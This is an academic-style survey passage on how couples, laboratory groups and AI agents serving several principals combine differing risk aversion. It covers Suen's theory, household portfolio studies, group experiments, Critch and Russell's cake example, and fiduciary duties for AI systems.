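A group with fixed weights inherits some features of its members' risk aversion, but not necessarily all. If every member's absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, so does the group's. Pratt and Zeckhauser study another feature, proper risk aversion, which means that someone who dislikes each of two independent gambles and has to take one still dislikes the other. All CRRA utility functions have this property. They prove that if every member has it, the group can never make two unacceptable gambles acceptable by taking both and dividing each separately. They left open whether this remains true when the members divide the combined result, although a computer search found no counterexample.

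A group that shares risk efficiently can also lack standard risk aversion even if every member has it, as Suen (2018) shows in *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing*. Kimball (1993) defined standard risk aversion as absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence that both fall as wealth rises. Absolute prudence, −u'''(x)/u''(x), governs precautionary saving. Kimball showed that these are the conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser always responds to an unwelcome, uninsurable risk by taking less of other risks, just as most people would hold less in shares if their wages became less secure.

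In Suen's example, one spouse has exponential utility with an absolute risk aversion of 0.1, and the other has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility with γ = 0.4. Their Pareto weights are 1.5 and 1, respectively. The couple has wealth of 4.5 and can invest in an asset that is equally likely to beat the safe return by 0.24 or fall short of it by 0.20. It borrows to invest 5.093. The couple then learns that its income will also change by −2, 0 or +2.6, each with probability one third. Alone, the first spouse would not change their investment in response to this kind of risk, and the second would invest less, but together they raise their investment to 5.105.

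This happens because the spouses differ, which makes the group's tolerance rise at an increasing rate with wealth. Suen's formula for the change in the group's prudence contains one term that is negative if every member's prudence falls with wealth. A second term is proportional to the variance of the slopes of the members' tolerances, so it is positive whenever the slopes differ. In the example, the second term outweighs the first at low wealth. The couple still shares efficiently and follows expected utility theory, and it increases its investment by only about 0.2 per cent.

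Suen proves that the group keeps standard risk aversion if each member's absolute tolerance is increasing and its square is a concave function of wealth. CRRA members do not meet this condition, because the square of τx is convex. But it is a sufficient condition, and Suen's formula gives an exact one for them. Let m be the average of the members' τ, weighted by their parts of an extra unit, and let q be the average of τ² with the same weights. The group's prudence falls with wealth exactly when

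q < m + 2m².

If every member has a γ of at least 1, each τ is at most 1, so q cannot exceed m and the condition always holds. The property can therefore fail only if some member is less risk-averse than a person with logarithmic utility (γ = 1). For example, it fails if two members have γ of 0.1 and 4 and the first receives a tenth of each extra unit, because q is then 10.1 and m + 2m² is 4.2.

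## What households and laboratory groups do

Real groups rarely state their sharing rule or the weight they give each member, so researchers have to infer both from behaviour. Most of the evidence on lasting groups comes from married couples, and most of the evidence on temporary groups comes from students in laboratories.

### How much spouses differ

The HILDA survey of Australian households asks adults how much financial risk they would take with spare cash, on a scale from 1 (substantial risk) to 4 (none). Gu, Peng and Zhang (2024), in *The Gender Gap in Household Bargaining Power*, used the answers of 4,336 married couples. The spouses gave different answers in 43 per cent of couples, compared with an expected 59 per cent if the same men and women had been paired at random. The husband was willing to take more risk in 31 per cent of couples, and the wife in 12 per cent. Most spouses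 who differed were one point apart.

The share of couples who differ in risk aversion seems much higher among older Americans. Neelakantan, Lazaryan and colleagues (2013), in *Portfolio Choice in a Two-Person Household*, report that nearly 80 per cent of 2,282 couples in the Health and Retirement Study differed, with husbands and wives about equally likely to be the less risk-averse spouse. Mazzocco had found a difference in only 48 per cent of couples in the same survey. Much of the gap probably arises because Neelakantan and colleagues used numerical estimates of γ, based on questions about whether people would take a job with a risky income, and a finer scale gives fewer couples identical scores.

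Serra-Garcia (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Conflict in the Household*, studied 5,336 German couples who rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The correlation between partners' ratings was 0.31 for risks in general and 0.40 for financial risks. Partners who had recently moved in together were less alike than those in established couples, and partners who stayed together grew more alike over time. Long-married spouses have therefore partly adapted to each other's attitudes by the time they are surveyed, which makes it harder to tell whose attitude shaped a joint decision.

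Serra-Garcia also provides indirect evidence on whether couples mainly insure each other's private consumption or mainly share things such as a house. A difference in risk attitudes is an advantage in the first case but a drawback in the second, because the partners want different amounts of risk in something they both have to live with. Between 2004 and 2017, 9.6 per cent of the German couples separated. Couples whose risk attitudes differed by one standard deviation more were nearly 10 per cent more likely to separate. Couples who differed more were also less likely to own their home, and their homes were more likely to need renovation.

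These results suggest that shared goods matter more to couples than mutual insurance does. They are correlations, but Serra-Garcia found a similar link to separation using only the changes in attitudes around the 2008 financial crisis. But couples do not share everything. Inkmann and colleagues cite several studies in which husbands receive a larger part of household consumption than wives. A typical couple is probably between a group with a common outcome and one that divides a total.

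### Couples that insure each other

Inkmann and colleagues treat all consumption as private and assume that the partners divide it efficiently. Their model follows a two-income couple from age 25 to 109, with retirement at 65. Its earnings pattern comes from data on 1,183 American couples. Stocks outperform cash by an average of 4 per cent a year, and the partners have equal Pareto weights. The table shows the average share of financial wealth that the couple puts into stocks over its life.

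| Partners' γ | Harmonic mean of γ | Average share in stocks | Relative increase over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 70% | – |
| 4 and 6 | 4.8 | 72% | 2.3% |
| 3 and 7 | 4.2 | 77% | 10.0% |
| 2 and 8 | 3.2 | 87% | 24.7% |

The harmonic mean accounts for nearly all of this increase. Averaged over life, a single investor with γ = 3.2 and the same income would hold a stock share within about 1 percentage point of the last couple's. Their shares at particular ages differ more when earnings are very uncertain. At age 60 the couple then has 65 per cent in stocks and the single investor 72 per cent, because bad earnings shift consumption towards the cautious partner and make the couple more cautious for a time.

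By comparison, the correlation between the partners' earnings has little effect on the share they hold in stocks. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 removes most of the benefit of having two separate incomes, but it lowers the share in stocks by only 2.2 per cent for partners with γ of 3 and 7.

Inkmann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in six waves of the HILDA survey between 2002 and 2022, with 6,158 couples, of whom 3,154 owned stocks at some point. Among owners with the same average answer to the question about risk, couples held 1.3 percentage points more of their wealth in stocks for each extra step between the partners' answers. This difference is small compared with the average share of 43 per cent, and is only just statistically significant at the usual level. But couples were 1.6 percentage points less likely to own any stocks for each extra step between their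 answers.

These estimates imply how much each partner's attitude matters when the two already differ. If one partner becomes one step more cautious, the couple's average answer rises by half a step, and the gap between the partners widens or narrows by one step.

| Who becomes one step more cautious | Change in the chance of owning stocks | Change in the share held by owners |
|---|---|---|
| The bolder partner | −6.0 points | −6.6 points |
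| The more cautious partner | −9.2 points | −4.0 points |

The cautious partner seems to have more influence on whether the couple buys stocks at all, and the bolder partner on how much it holds if it does. Inkmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower ownership. In their model, partners who can insure each other save less as a precaution, so fewer of them find it worth paying the fixed costs of entering the market. The second explanation is that partners who disagree may fail to reach a decision and stay out. The couples who do own stocks would then be those who managed to cooperate, and perhaps those in which the bolder partner prevailed, so selection could explain the larger share among owners.

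Even without selection, the result does not show that partners insure each other. Suppose that people who answer 2, 3 and 4 want to hold 60, 40 and 30 per cent in stocks. A couple that averages its preferred shares holds 40 per cent if both answer 3, but 45 per cent if one answers 2 and the other 4. The positive effect of the gap therefore fits both efficient sharing and the averaging of preferred shares. It fits less well with the averaging of γs, because a wider gap around the same average should then make no difference. This last comparison assumes that the four answers are evenly spaced in γ.

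Inkmann and colleagues also point out that the effect is close in size to the one in their model, where partners with γ of 4 and 6 hold 1.1 percentage points more in stocks over their working lives than partners who both have γ of 5. But a step on a four-point scale is not a unit of γ, so this agreement is weak evidence.

### The dispute over husbands' and wives' influence

Gu and colleagues asked which spouse's attitude to risk counts for more. They inferred each spouse's weight from the couple's portfolio. If the holdings are close to what the husband would choose alone, his weight must be large. They did not rely on what couples say, because around 59 per cent of couples report sharing financial decisions equally and spouses sometimes give conflicting accounts.

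Their model averages the spouses' preferred risky shares using weights β_h and β_w that add up to one, so the household's γ is the weighted harmonic mean of the husband's γ_h and the wife's γ_w. The household invests only if the benefit exceeds a fixed cost of entering the stock market. Gu and colleagues fitted the weights, costs and other parameters to four waves of HILDA data from 2006 to 2018. On average, husbands had a weight of about 0.6 and wives about 0.4. Spouses had more weight if they earned more than their partner or were the only one with a job. Differences of this kind explained about half of the gap between husbands' and wives' weights, and Gu and colleagues attribute the rest to gender. Most of that remainder came from couples in which both spouses said that the husband made the financial decisions. With German data, the weights were 0.69 for husbands and 0.31 for wives.

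In a simpler regression in the same paper, however, wives' attitudes predicted stock ownership at least as well as husbands' did. Each step towards caution was associated with a lower chance that the couple owned stocks, by 11.2 percentage points for the husband's answer and 12.9 for the wife's. With controls for age, education, income and wealth, the figures were 8.1 and 9.0 points. The larger weight for husbands therefore has to come from the amounts that couples held and from the structure of the model.

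That structure matters a great deal because the survey answers are a weak measure of γ as the model defines it. In the model's estimates, moving from the boldest answer to the most cautious one raises a spouse's γ by only about half, while a typical error in the answer changes it by a factor of about 14. The two spouses' errors have a correlation of −0.98, so the model in effect assigns many couples a far larger disagreement than their answers show, and the weights depend heavily on these disagreements.

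Aliyev objects to the averaging formula itself. Gu and colleagues state that, under certain conditions, it is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the spouses' utilities, as the standard collective model of the household assumes. A simple form of the mean-variance utility that they use shows where the argument goes wrong. A spouse whose household puts a share α of its wealth into the risky asset gets

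αμ − ½γα²σ².

The most this spouse can get is μ²/(2γσ²), which is proportional to 1/γ. The weighted sum of the two spouses' best results therefore equals the best result for one person whose tolerance is the weighted average of theirs. According to Aliyev, this is essentially what Gu and colleagues prove. But the spouses reach their best results at different values of α, and the household has only one portfolio. At any common α, the weighted sum is

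αμ − ½(β_hγ_h + β_wγ_w)α²σ²,

so a household that maximises it acts on the arithmetic mean of the γs, not the harmonic mean.

The choice of mean changes the estimated weights. Suppose a husband has γ = 2, his wife has γ = 4, and they invest as someone with γ = 2.5 would. The husband's weight is 60 per cent under the harmonic mean and 75 per cent under the arithmetic mean, which is higher for the same weights and so needs more weight on his lower γ to reach 2.5. Since husbands are more often the less risk-averse spouse, Aliyev concludes that Gu and colleagues overestimate wives' influence overall. In couples where the wife is less risk-averse, they underestimate it. Aliyev does not give a corrected estimate.

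Aliyev's criticism of the derivation is right, but the formula may still suit couples who divide consumption efficiently, because the couple's risk tolerance is then an average of the spouses' tolerances, weighted by their shares of consumption. Inkmann and colleagues accordingly use Gu and colleagues' formula as an approximation to their own model. But then weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would mainly describe how spouses divide consumption, which is not the same as their bargaining power.

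Thörnqvist and Vardardottir, cited by Aliyev, found in Swedish administrative data that households took less risk when wives had more bargaining power. This supports the broader claim that bargaining power affects portfolios, but it does not help to choose between the two means because it fits any rule that gives a more powerful spouse more influence.

### Richer couples

Wealthier households usually hold a larger share of their wealth in stocks. Neelakantan and colleagues explain this with a model in which a couple shares consumption and maximises a weighted sum of CRRA utilities. The less risk-averse spouse gains influence as the couple becomes wealthier. In their simulation, spouses with γ of 4.8 and 8.2 would hold 48.4 and 28.2 per cent in stocks if each decided alone. The couple's share rises from near 28.2 per cent to near 48.4 per cent as its wealth grows from 1,000 to 400,000 dollars.

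Where this shift occurs depends on the unit of money, so Neelakantan and colleagues choose a wealth level and rescale one spouse's utility so that the couple's γ at that level is halfway between the two spouses' values. Aliyev criticises this adjustment as arbitrary.

In the American data, couples with 10 per cent more financial wealth had about 0.8 percentage points more of it in stocks. This is consistent with the model, but also with several others. For example, people may need a minimum level of consumption before they take risks, or regard some goods as luxuries. The regression estimates one effect for all couples, but the model implies that wealth should not affect the share in stocks for the 22 per cent whose spouses are equally risk averse. A sharper test would separate couples by how much the spouses differ in risk aversion.

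It also combines couples who own stocks with the slightly larger number who own none. Inkmann and colleagues separated the decision to own stocks from the decision about how much to hold in the Australian data. Wealthier couples were much more likely to own stocks, but among owners, wealth had no significant effect on the share held in stocks. That pattern suggests fixed costs of entering the market more than a gradual transfer of influence to the bolder spouse. It is not decisive, because wealth also has an opposing effect, since people whose savings are large compared with their future wages have reason to hold a smaller share in stocks.

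Neelakantan and colleagues took an arithmetic mean of the spouses' γs, weighted by bargaining power, which they measured by years of education. Couples with a higher mean held less in stocks. The mean predicted portfolios slightly better than the husband's γ alone, but hardly better than the wife's. The regression using the mean explained 25.81 per cent of the variation, and the one using the wife's γ explained 25.80 per cent. The data therefore give little reason to prefer this average to a rule under which the wife's attitude to risk alone decides.

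### Groups that talk until they agree

Experimenters can ask people what they would choose alone and then observe what they choose together. *The influence of spouses on household decision making under risk* (Carlsson, Martinsson, Qin and Sutter, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind with married couples in rural China. Aliyev calls its approach to measuring unequal influence promising, but adds that it includes no model. Without a model, researchers cannot convert a measure of influence into Pareto weights or use it to predict what the couple would do with other gambles.

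In most laboratory studies of group risk-taking, strangers talk and then make one choice that applies to all of them. They cannot share risk efficiently, so they can only persuade one another, compromise or vote.

Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the early 1960s. Some found that groups took more risk than individuals on average, and others that they took less. Economists, including Shupp and Williams (2008), Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), and Masclet and colleagues (2009), returned to the subject in the 2000s. Most of these studies compare the average group with the average individual, which does not show whose preference prevailed. For example, a group that always follows its median member can take more or less risk than its members would on average, depending on who is in it.

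Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, directly examined each member's influence. They put people in groups of five and gave them a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the chance of the higher prize rising down the list. The number of safe choices measured caution. Before any discussion, each member privately stated what the group should choose. The members then talked face to face, without an experimenter in the room, and could decide however they liked. Chance determined whether the group's decision or one member's private choice counted, and the outcome applied to everyone, so members had a reason to state privately what they wanted for the group.

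This last feature distinguishes the study from a similar experiment by Zhang and Casari (2012), in which members sent each other proposals until they agreed. Zhang and Casari treated the first proposals as the members' individual preferences. Ambrus and colleagues object that a first proposal may be a bargaining move, because someone who expects to compromise has a reason to start with an extreme position.

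Ambrus and colleagues ranked the five members of each group from least to most cautious and estimated how strongly the group's choice depended on the choice of the member at each rank. The median member, the second least cautious member and the most cautious member each had a significant influence. The results ruled out both equal weighting of all members and a rule in which only the median counts. The estimates were consistent with the group choosing a weighted average of its members' choices, with no general shift towards risk or caution from deciding as a group.

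On average, though, the group's choice was very close to the median, because the influence of the most cautious member roughly offset that of the second least cautious. This explains why groups in the experiment were more cautious than individuals. Suppose the members would make 2, 5, 7, 7 and 8 safe choices. Their average is 5.8, but a group that follows the median makes 7. The gap arises because one unusually bold member lowers the average, without anyone becoming more cautious. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments had conflicting results because the median person was more cautious than the average in some tasks and bolder in others.

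A bargaining model by Banks and Duggan gives one possible reason why a group's decision falls between the mean and the median of its members' wishes. In each round, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal and the others vote on it. Impatient members accept almost any proposal, so each member's wishes count about equally and the expected result is close to the mean. Patient members reject extreme proposals and wait for better ones, so the result is close to the median. When patience is intermediate, members near the median have more influence than those at the extremes. The model does not explain the strong influence of the most cautious member. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that arguments for caution may be especially persuasive.

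The experiment also offers evidence that a person's influence depends more on where their view ranks within the group than on their personality. Each subject took part in several groups. A subject's rank within a group was a better explanation than their identity for how far their own choice was from the group's. The same person could be influential in one group and have little effect in another where their view was extreme.

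Discussion also changed people's preferences. In later private choices, subjects moved towards their previous group's decision, and those with extreme preferences moved the most. The spouses in Serra-Garcia's data who grew more alike may have shifted in a similar way over many years. The formulas in earlier sections treat each member's γ as fixed, so they leave out this part of how real groups reach agreement.

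### Whether anyone has observed a reversal

None of these studies directly tests the prediction that a group can take more risk when one of its members becomes more cautious. Gu and colleagues could not have found such a reversal, because their formula rules it out. They acknowledge this and cite Mazzocco's theorem as an example of a model that allows it. Neelakantan and colleagues' average of γs also rules it out.

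The Australian estimates of Inkmann and colleagues allow for a reversal, but they imply that greater caution in either partner lowers both the chance of owning stocks and the share that owners hold. These are average effects across all couples, so a reversal among rich couples with one very cautious partner could be hidden if most couples' levels of caution are only a step apart.

If groups added their members' utilities with constant weights, and payoffs were large on the scale of those utilities, making the most cautious member even more cautious could make the group bolder. The laboratory experiment by Ambrus and colleagues comes closer to testing this prediction, and in it the most cautious member pulled the group towards caution. This counts against a reversal at the stakes used, but it is little evidence about other stakes, because the theory predicts reversals only at some payoff levels.

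The HILDA survey could provide a more direct test. In the sample that Gu and colleagues used, one spouse answered 1 or 2 and the other answered 3 in 9.6 per cent of cases, or about 900 observations. In another 4.3 per cent, or about 400, one spouse answered 1 or 2 and the other answered 4, meaning unwilling to take any financial risk. If constant weights describe couples' choices, the second group could hold more in stocks than the first among rich couples. If couples instead average their preferred shares or their γs, the second group should hold less at every level of wealth.

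An experiment could avoid the problem that couples choose each other by assigning partners. Researchers could measure people's γ, pair the same bold person with increasingly cautious partners, and repeat the choices with all payoffs multiplied by ten. People with constant relative risk aversion who chose alone would make the same choices at both scales. A pair that added utilities with constant weights would move towards the bold member's choice at the higher stakes, while a pair that averaged preferred shares would not move. Some pairs would need to receive a common outcome, and others a total with the chance to agree in advance how to divide it.

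## An AI system that takes risks for several principals

When an AI agent invests a family's savings, bids for contracts on behalf of a team or plans for several organisations, its designer has to specify in advance how to combine the principals' risk aversion. Spouses and laboratory groups can talk until they agree, and researchers then have to infer which rule they followed.

Researchers have proposed such agents but have paid little attention to differences in risk aversion. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest office software controlled by a whole team, household robots that answer to a family, and a security system shared by several companies or nations, but they study disagreement about facts. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss AI systems whose operators have legal duties to several people, and use investment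 mainly to show how the law can define those people's interests. Neither paper works out how much risk an agent should take when its principals have different values of γ. The investment and bidding examples that follow apply the economic theory and do not come from either paper.

### What the designer has to decide

Suppose two organisations each put 200,000 dollars into a fund that an AI agent manages. The first has γ = 3 and the second has γ = 6. The risky asset returns 6 percentage points a year more than the safe one on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, so the ratio of mean to variance is 1.5. Investing alone, the first organisation would put 50 per cent of its money in the risky asset and the second 25 per cent.

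The designer first needs to know whether the agent can divide the results between the organisations. If it can, an efficient division gives the first organisation two thirds of every small gain or loss, because its absolute risk tolerance is twice the second's. The group's γ is then the harmonic mean, 4, and the agent puts 37.5 per cent of the fund, or 150,000 dollars, at risk. The first organisation bears the risk on 100,000 dollars and the second on 50,000, as each would have chosen alone. If the organisations must split every result equally, no portfolio suits both. Giving them equal influence then makes the group's γ the arithmetic mean, 4.5, and the risky share 33.3 per cent.

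Whether the principals agree on a bid can depend on whether the agent has the power to divide the fund among them. Suppose the agent can bid for a contract that is equally likely to raise the fund from $400,000 to $600,000 or reduce it to $340,000. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each organisation's part, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Decision and division | First organisation receives | Worth to first | Second organisation receives | Worth to second |
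|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Bid, equal split | 300,000 or 170,000 | 209,200 | 300,000 or 170,000 | 193,100 |
| Bid, efficient division | 339,400 or 160,700 | 205,400 | 260,600 or 179,300 | 200,100 |

The second organisation would rather decline the contract with an equal split, but both organisations want it with the efficient division. An agent that can only answer yes or no would have to disappoint one of them. It would avoid this if it could also propose a binding division.

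The designer must also choose the weights, which matter most when both organisations receive the same result. If the first organisation has twice the second's weight at the present level of wealth, the group's γ falls from 4.5 to 4 and the risky share rises to 37.5 per cent. The agent would choose the same share with an efficient division and equal holdings, so no one could tell from the portfolio alone which rule the designer had used.

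If the agent can divide the results, contributions are a natural basis for the weights. Suppose the first organisation supplied 300,000 dollars and the second 100,000. If the agent chooses weights that make this split of the starting total efficient, it puts 43.75 per cent of the money, or 175,000 dollars, at risk. Two separate accounts would put the same total at risk, with 150,000 dollars from the first organisation and 25,000 from the second.

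### How the unit of account decides the risk

The remaining choices concern the scale of each principal's utility and the reference level of outcomes. Suppose the designer overlooks these choices and adds the two usual CRRA utilities with equal weights. The organisations split every result equally, so each now has 200,000 dollars. The agent's portfolio then depends on the unit in which its software records this money. The last two columns show each organisation's annual loss, in certainty equivalents, compared with its own preferred share.

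| Unit of account | Recorded level | Second organisation's influence | Share at risk | Yearly loss to first | Yearly loss to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 200,000 | almost 0% | 50% | 0 dollars | 1,500 dollars |
| 100,000 dollars | 2 | 11% | 45% | 30 dollars | 960 dollars |
| 200,000 dollars | 1 | 50% | 33% | 333 dollars | 167 dollars |
| 400,000 dollars | 0.5 | 89% | 26% | 664 dollars | 5 dollars |
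| 1 million dollars | 0.2 | 99% | 25% | 744 dollars | almost 0 dollars |

The organisations, their money and the market are the same in every row. If a programmer stores amounts in dollars, the agent in effect serves only the bolder organisation, and if the programmer stores them in millions, it serves the cautious one. The fault would be hard to spot from the agent's behaviour, because every share in the table lies between the shares the two organisations would choose alone and so could pass for a compromise.

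The same fault affects the bid. With an equal split, an agent that adds the raw utilities bids for the contract if its unit is smaller than about 207,000 dollars and declines if the unit is larger.

The choice of time unit causes the same problem for an agent that makes plans. If a schedule leaves two colleagues with two free hours each, the level is 2 in hours and 120 in minutes. If their values of γ are 3 and 6, the more cautious colleague has 11 per cent of the influence when the agent counts in hours and almost none when it counts in minutes.

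The designer can fix this with Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, which gives all principals the same marginal utility at a reference level z and measures outcomes in multiples of z. These multiples are the same whether money is counted in dollars, thousands or millions. If z is 200,000 dollars, the agent puts 33.3 per cent at risk whatever unit its software uses. This share also minimises the organisations' combined loss, at 500 dollars a year. The agent narrowly accepts the contract in every unit, because on the new scale the bid is worth about 8,600 dollars to the first organisation and costs the second about 7,700.

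Normalisation removes the effect of the unit but not the effect of wealth. If z stays at 200,000 dollars and each organisation's half of the fund grows to 400,000, the agent raises the risky share to 45 per cent. If each half shrinks to 100,000, the agent lowers the share to 26 per cent. These figures match two rows of the table, but here they result from a real change in the organisations' wealth, and the designer can ask the organisations whether they accept such adjustments. At 400,000 dollars each, monotonicity also fails slightly. If the agent learns that the second organisation's γ is 5 rather than 6, it reduces the risky share from 45 to 44.1 per cent.

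Resetting z to current wealth every year would keep the share at 33.3 per cent but make the agent's plans unstable. Using a single fixed γ of 4.5 would sometimes violate unanimity.

A designer who trains the agent on people's behaviour still has to choose a scale for each person's rewards. In one common approach, software observes what someone does and infers a reward function, a numerical score that the agent later tries to maximise. Benthall and Shekman note that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a known weakness of this method. Behaviour does not determine the function's scale, so the designer cannot tell from a principal's choices how much that principal's rewards should count when the agent adds them to someone else's.

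### Principals who disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell study agents whose principals assign different probabilities to the same events. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake and must give it to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

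Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split, so both prefer this bet. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will not follow this plan. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the weight, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If she has more, it always gives her the whole cake. At the two boundary weights, the robot can vary its choice with the colour, but either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

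When Alice evaluates the plan in advance, she multiplies her utility from a red cake by 0.9. Once the cake turns out to be red, she is certain of it, so her expected utility no longer includes the 0.9. To keep to the plan, the robot has to multiply her weight by 0.9 instead.

Critch and Russell prove this for any finite sequence of observations and actions. Let w₁ and w₂ be the starting weights, o₁, …, o_t the agent's observations so far, and a₁, …, a_(t−1) its earlier actions. At step t, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses the action a that maximises

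w₁ × P₁(o₁, …, o_t | a₁, …, a_(t−1)) × E₁[u₁ | history, a] + w₂ × P₂(o₁, …, o_t | a₁, …, a_(t−1)) × E₂[u₂ | history, a].

P₁ is the probability that the first principal would have assigned to these observations if that principal had known which actions the agent would take. E₁ is the same principal's expected utility, assuming the agent also follows the rule at every later step, so one can solve the problem backwards from the last step. The agent uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

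If the cake is red, Alice's and Bob's weights change from equal to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If Alice had been only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, giving Alice the whole cake would have scored 18, and the robot would have cut it. A chance p of the whole cake is worth the same as half for certain when 30p = 20, so, given their aversion to risk, the robot should bet on their disagreement only if each of them is more than two thirds sure.

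The proof treats the weights as probabilities. The agent can choose between plans at random, so every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the principals' initial expected utilities. Critch and Russell then imagine that a coin lands on Alice with probability w₁ and on Bob with probability w₂. If it lands on Alice, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts, and likewise for Bob. The best plan for this imaginary problem also maximises the weighted sum. The agent never sees the coin, but each observation gives it evidence about how the coin landed, and the updated probabilities are the new weights. If the principals have the same beliefs, observations give no evidence about the coin, so the weights stay constant and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

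Changes in the weights also affect how much risk an agent takes. Suppose two organisations give their agent equal starting weights, normalised at 200,000 dollars. The first puts the probability of high demand for their services in any given quarter at 60 per cent, and the second puts it at 40 per cent. Each quarter of high demand multiplies the first organisation's weight relative to the second's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each quarter of low demand divides it by 1.5. Later, when each organisation still has 200,000 dollars, the agent makes an investment that the two organisations agree about.

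| Quarters so far | First organisation's share of the weight | Group γ | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high | 84% | 3.5 | 43% |
| 2 high, 2 low | 50% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 4 low | 16% | 5.5 | 27% |

The agent takes more or less risk because the two organisations have in effect been making bets in which the stake is influence over its later decisions. This happens even though neither organisation's attitude to risk has changed and the investment has nothing to do with demand.

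These bets can make the weights very unequal. If demand is high in 24 of 40 quarters, the first organisation ends up with about 26 times the second's weight (1.5⁸). That may be acceptable between companies that understood the arrangement. It is harder to defend in a family, where a member who made poor forecasts ten years ago would have almost no say over the family's current home.

The unanimity behind the bet is also open to doubt, because Alice and Bob both expect 27 and they can't both be right. One of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whereas cutting the cake would certainly have given them a total of 40. Anyone who used the same probabilities for both of them would therefore find that the bet lowers the sum of their utilities.

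Critch and Russell's theorem also requires that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell suggest that later work should help principals share information first, perhaps in exchange for changes in their weights. They add that the principals must remain willing to uphold the agreement after the bets are settled. Critch and Russell want to make shared systems attractive because, if two nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do, each may build its own in a hurry, with less time to make it safe. A policy that lets each nation expect to benefit from its own forecasts could persuade both to share a system.

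### Preferences pooled in training

Many people influence an AI system without giving it instructions, because developers train models on the judgements of many raters. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) cites a growing body of research, much of it from 2024 and 2025, that uses voting rules and social choice theory to combine diverse preferences into a training objective. The paper itself studies a different kind of aggregation, in which one designer combines the outputs of several copies of a model.

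A simple case shows what pooling does to risk attitudes. One widely used method shows raters two options, asks which is better, and fits a single reward function r to all the answers. The usual statistical model assumes that raters choose A over B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the options are to bid for the contract with an equal split or to decline. Anyone with γ below about 4.5 would bid. If 60 per cent of the raters have γ = 3, the other 40 per cent have γ = 6, and all answer according to their preferences, 60 per cent favour bidding. The fitted reward for bidding then exceeds the reward for declining by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so an agent that maximises the reward will bid.

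The raters only say which option they prefer, so the unit of account has no effect and the reward does not reflect how much they care. If the contract's worse result were a fund of 300,000 dollars and its better result were high enough for the same 60 per cent to want it, the fitted rewards would be the same, but the bid would be much worse for the cautious raters. Choosing between two options in this way amounts to majority voting, with its advantages, but also its failure to account for how strongly people object.

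Developers can also consult people about the rules an AI system should follow. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It found that they largely agreed with its published rules, and it changed some of the rules where they did not. With this approach, the developer considers people's views when writing the rules, so the agent does not have to weigh those views against one another each time it acts.

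### Legal duties to several beneficiaries

The law has long dealt with agents who serve several people with conflicting interests. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, a doctor or a company director, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards those who rely on them. Benthall and Shekman describe how to build an AI system for an operator with such duties. The designer establishes the social and legal context, identifies the principals, assesses their best interests and combines those interests into one objective. The designer then checks that the system is loyal to this objective and meets the standard of care required in that context. The law in this area is unsettled, and Benthall and Shekman warn that following their steps cannot guarantee compliance.

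They regard choosing a method for combining interests as an ethical decision and do not recommend a formula. They discuss leaving some alternatives unranked as one option. A system can calculate which choices are Pareto-efficient without deciding between them. In the example with γ of 3 and 6, every risky share from 25 to 50 per cent is efficient if both organisations experience the same result. The calculation would rule out shares of 20 or 60 per cent, but someone would still have to choose within the range.

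Trustees and company directors have a duty of impartiality. According to Benthall and Shekman, this duty forbids them to let self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance beneficiaries' interests, but it does not oblige them to treat all beneficiaries equally. Directors may change the weight they give to different classes of shareholders as circumstances change. Any share from 25 to 50 per cent could therefore be consistent with the duty if the fiduciary had a proper reason for it.

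An agent that serves one organisation because its programmer stored amounts in dollars has no such reason. Nobody intended to favour anyone, so the duty of care, which covers accidental harm, may be the better legal comparison. Benthall and Shekman's example of likely negligence is inductive bias, the assumptions that a machine-learning system relies on when its data leave much undetermined. Designers often leave these assumptions at their default settings. A unit of account that determines how much risk people bear is a similar default.

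In some fields, the law replaces individual preferences with a common standard. The prudent investor rule, which many American states have adopted, requires trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman describe the trustee's task under this rule as maximising risk-adjusted returns, and point out that the rule does not require trustees to follow beneficiaries' idiosyncratic wishes. If one beneficiary objects to certain shares on political grounds, for instance, the trustee need not sell them.

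However, risk-adjusted returns do not determine how much risk to take. In the example, the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation is 0.3 whether the fund holds 25 or 50 per cent in the risky asset. Comparing risk-adjusted returns helps an agent choose a good mix of risky assets, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing between the portfolio that suits a principal with γ = 3 and the one that suits a principal with γ = 6.

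When the law gives one class of principals priority over another, Benthall and Shekman suggest lexicographic methods. The system first finds the best options for the class with priority and considers the other class only to break ties. This avoids all questions about utility scales. The group's risk tolerance rises whenever the first-ranked principal's does, and that principal also gets the power that a single person has in Hayashi's theorem.

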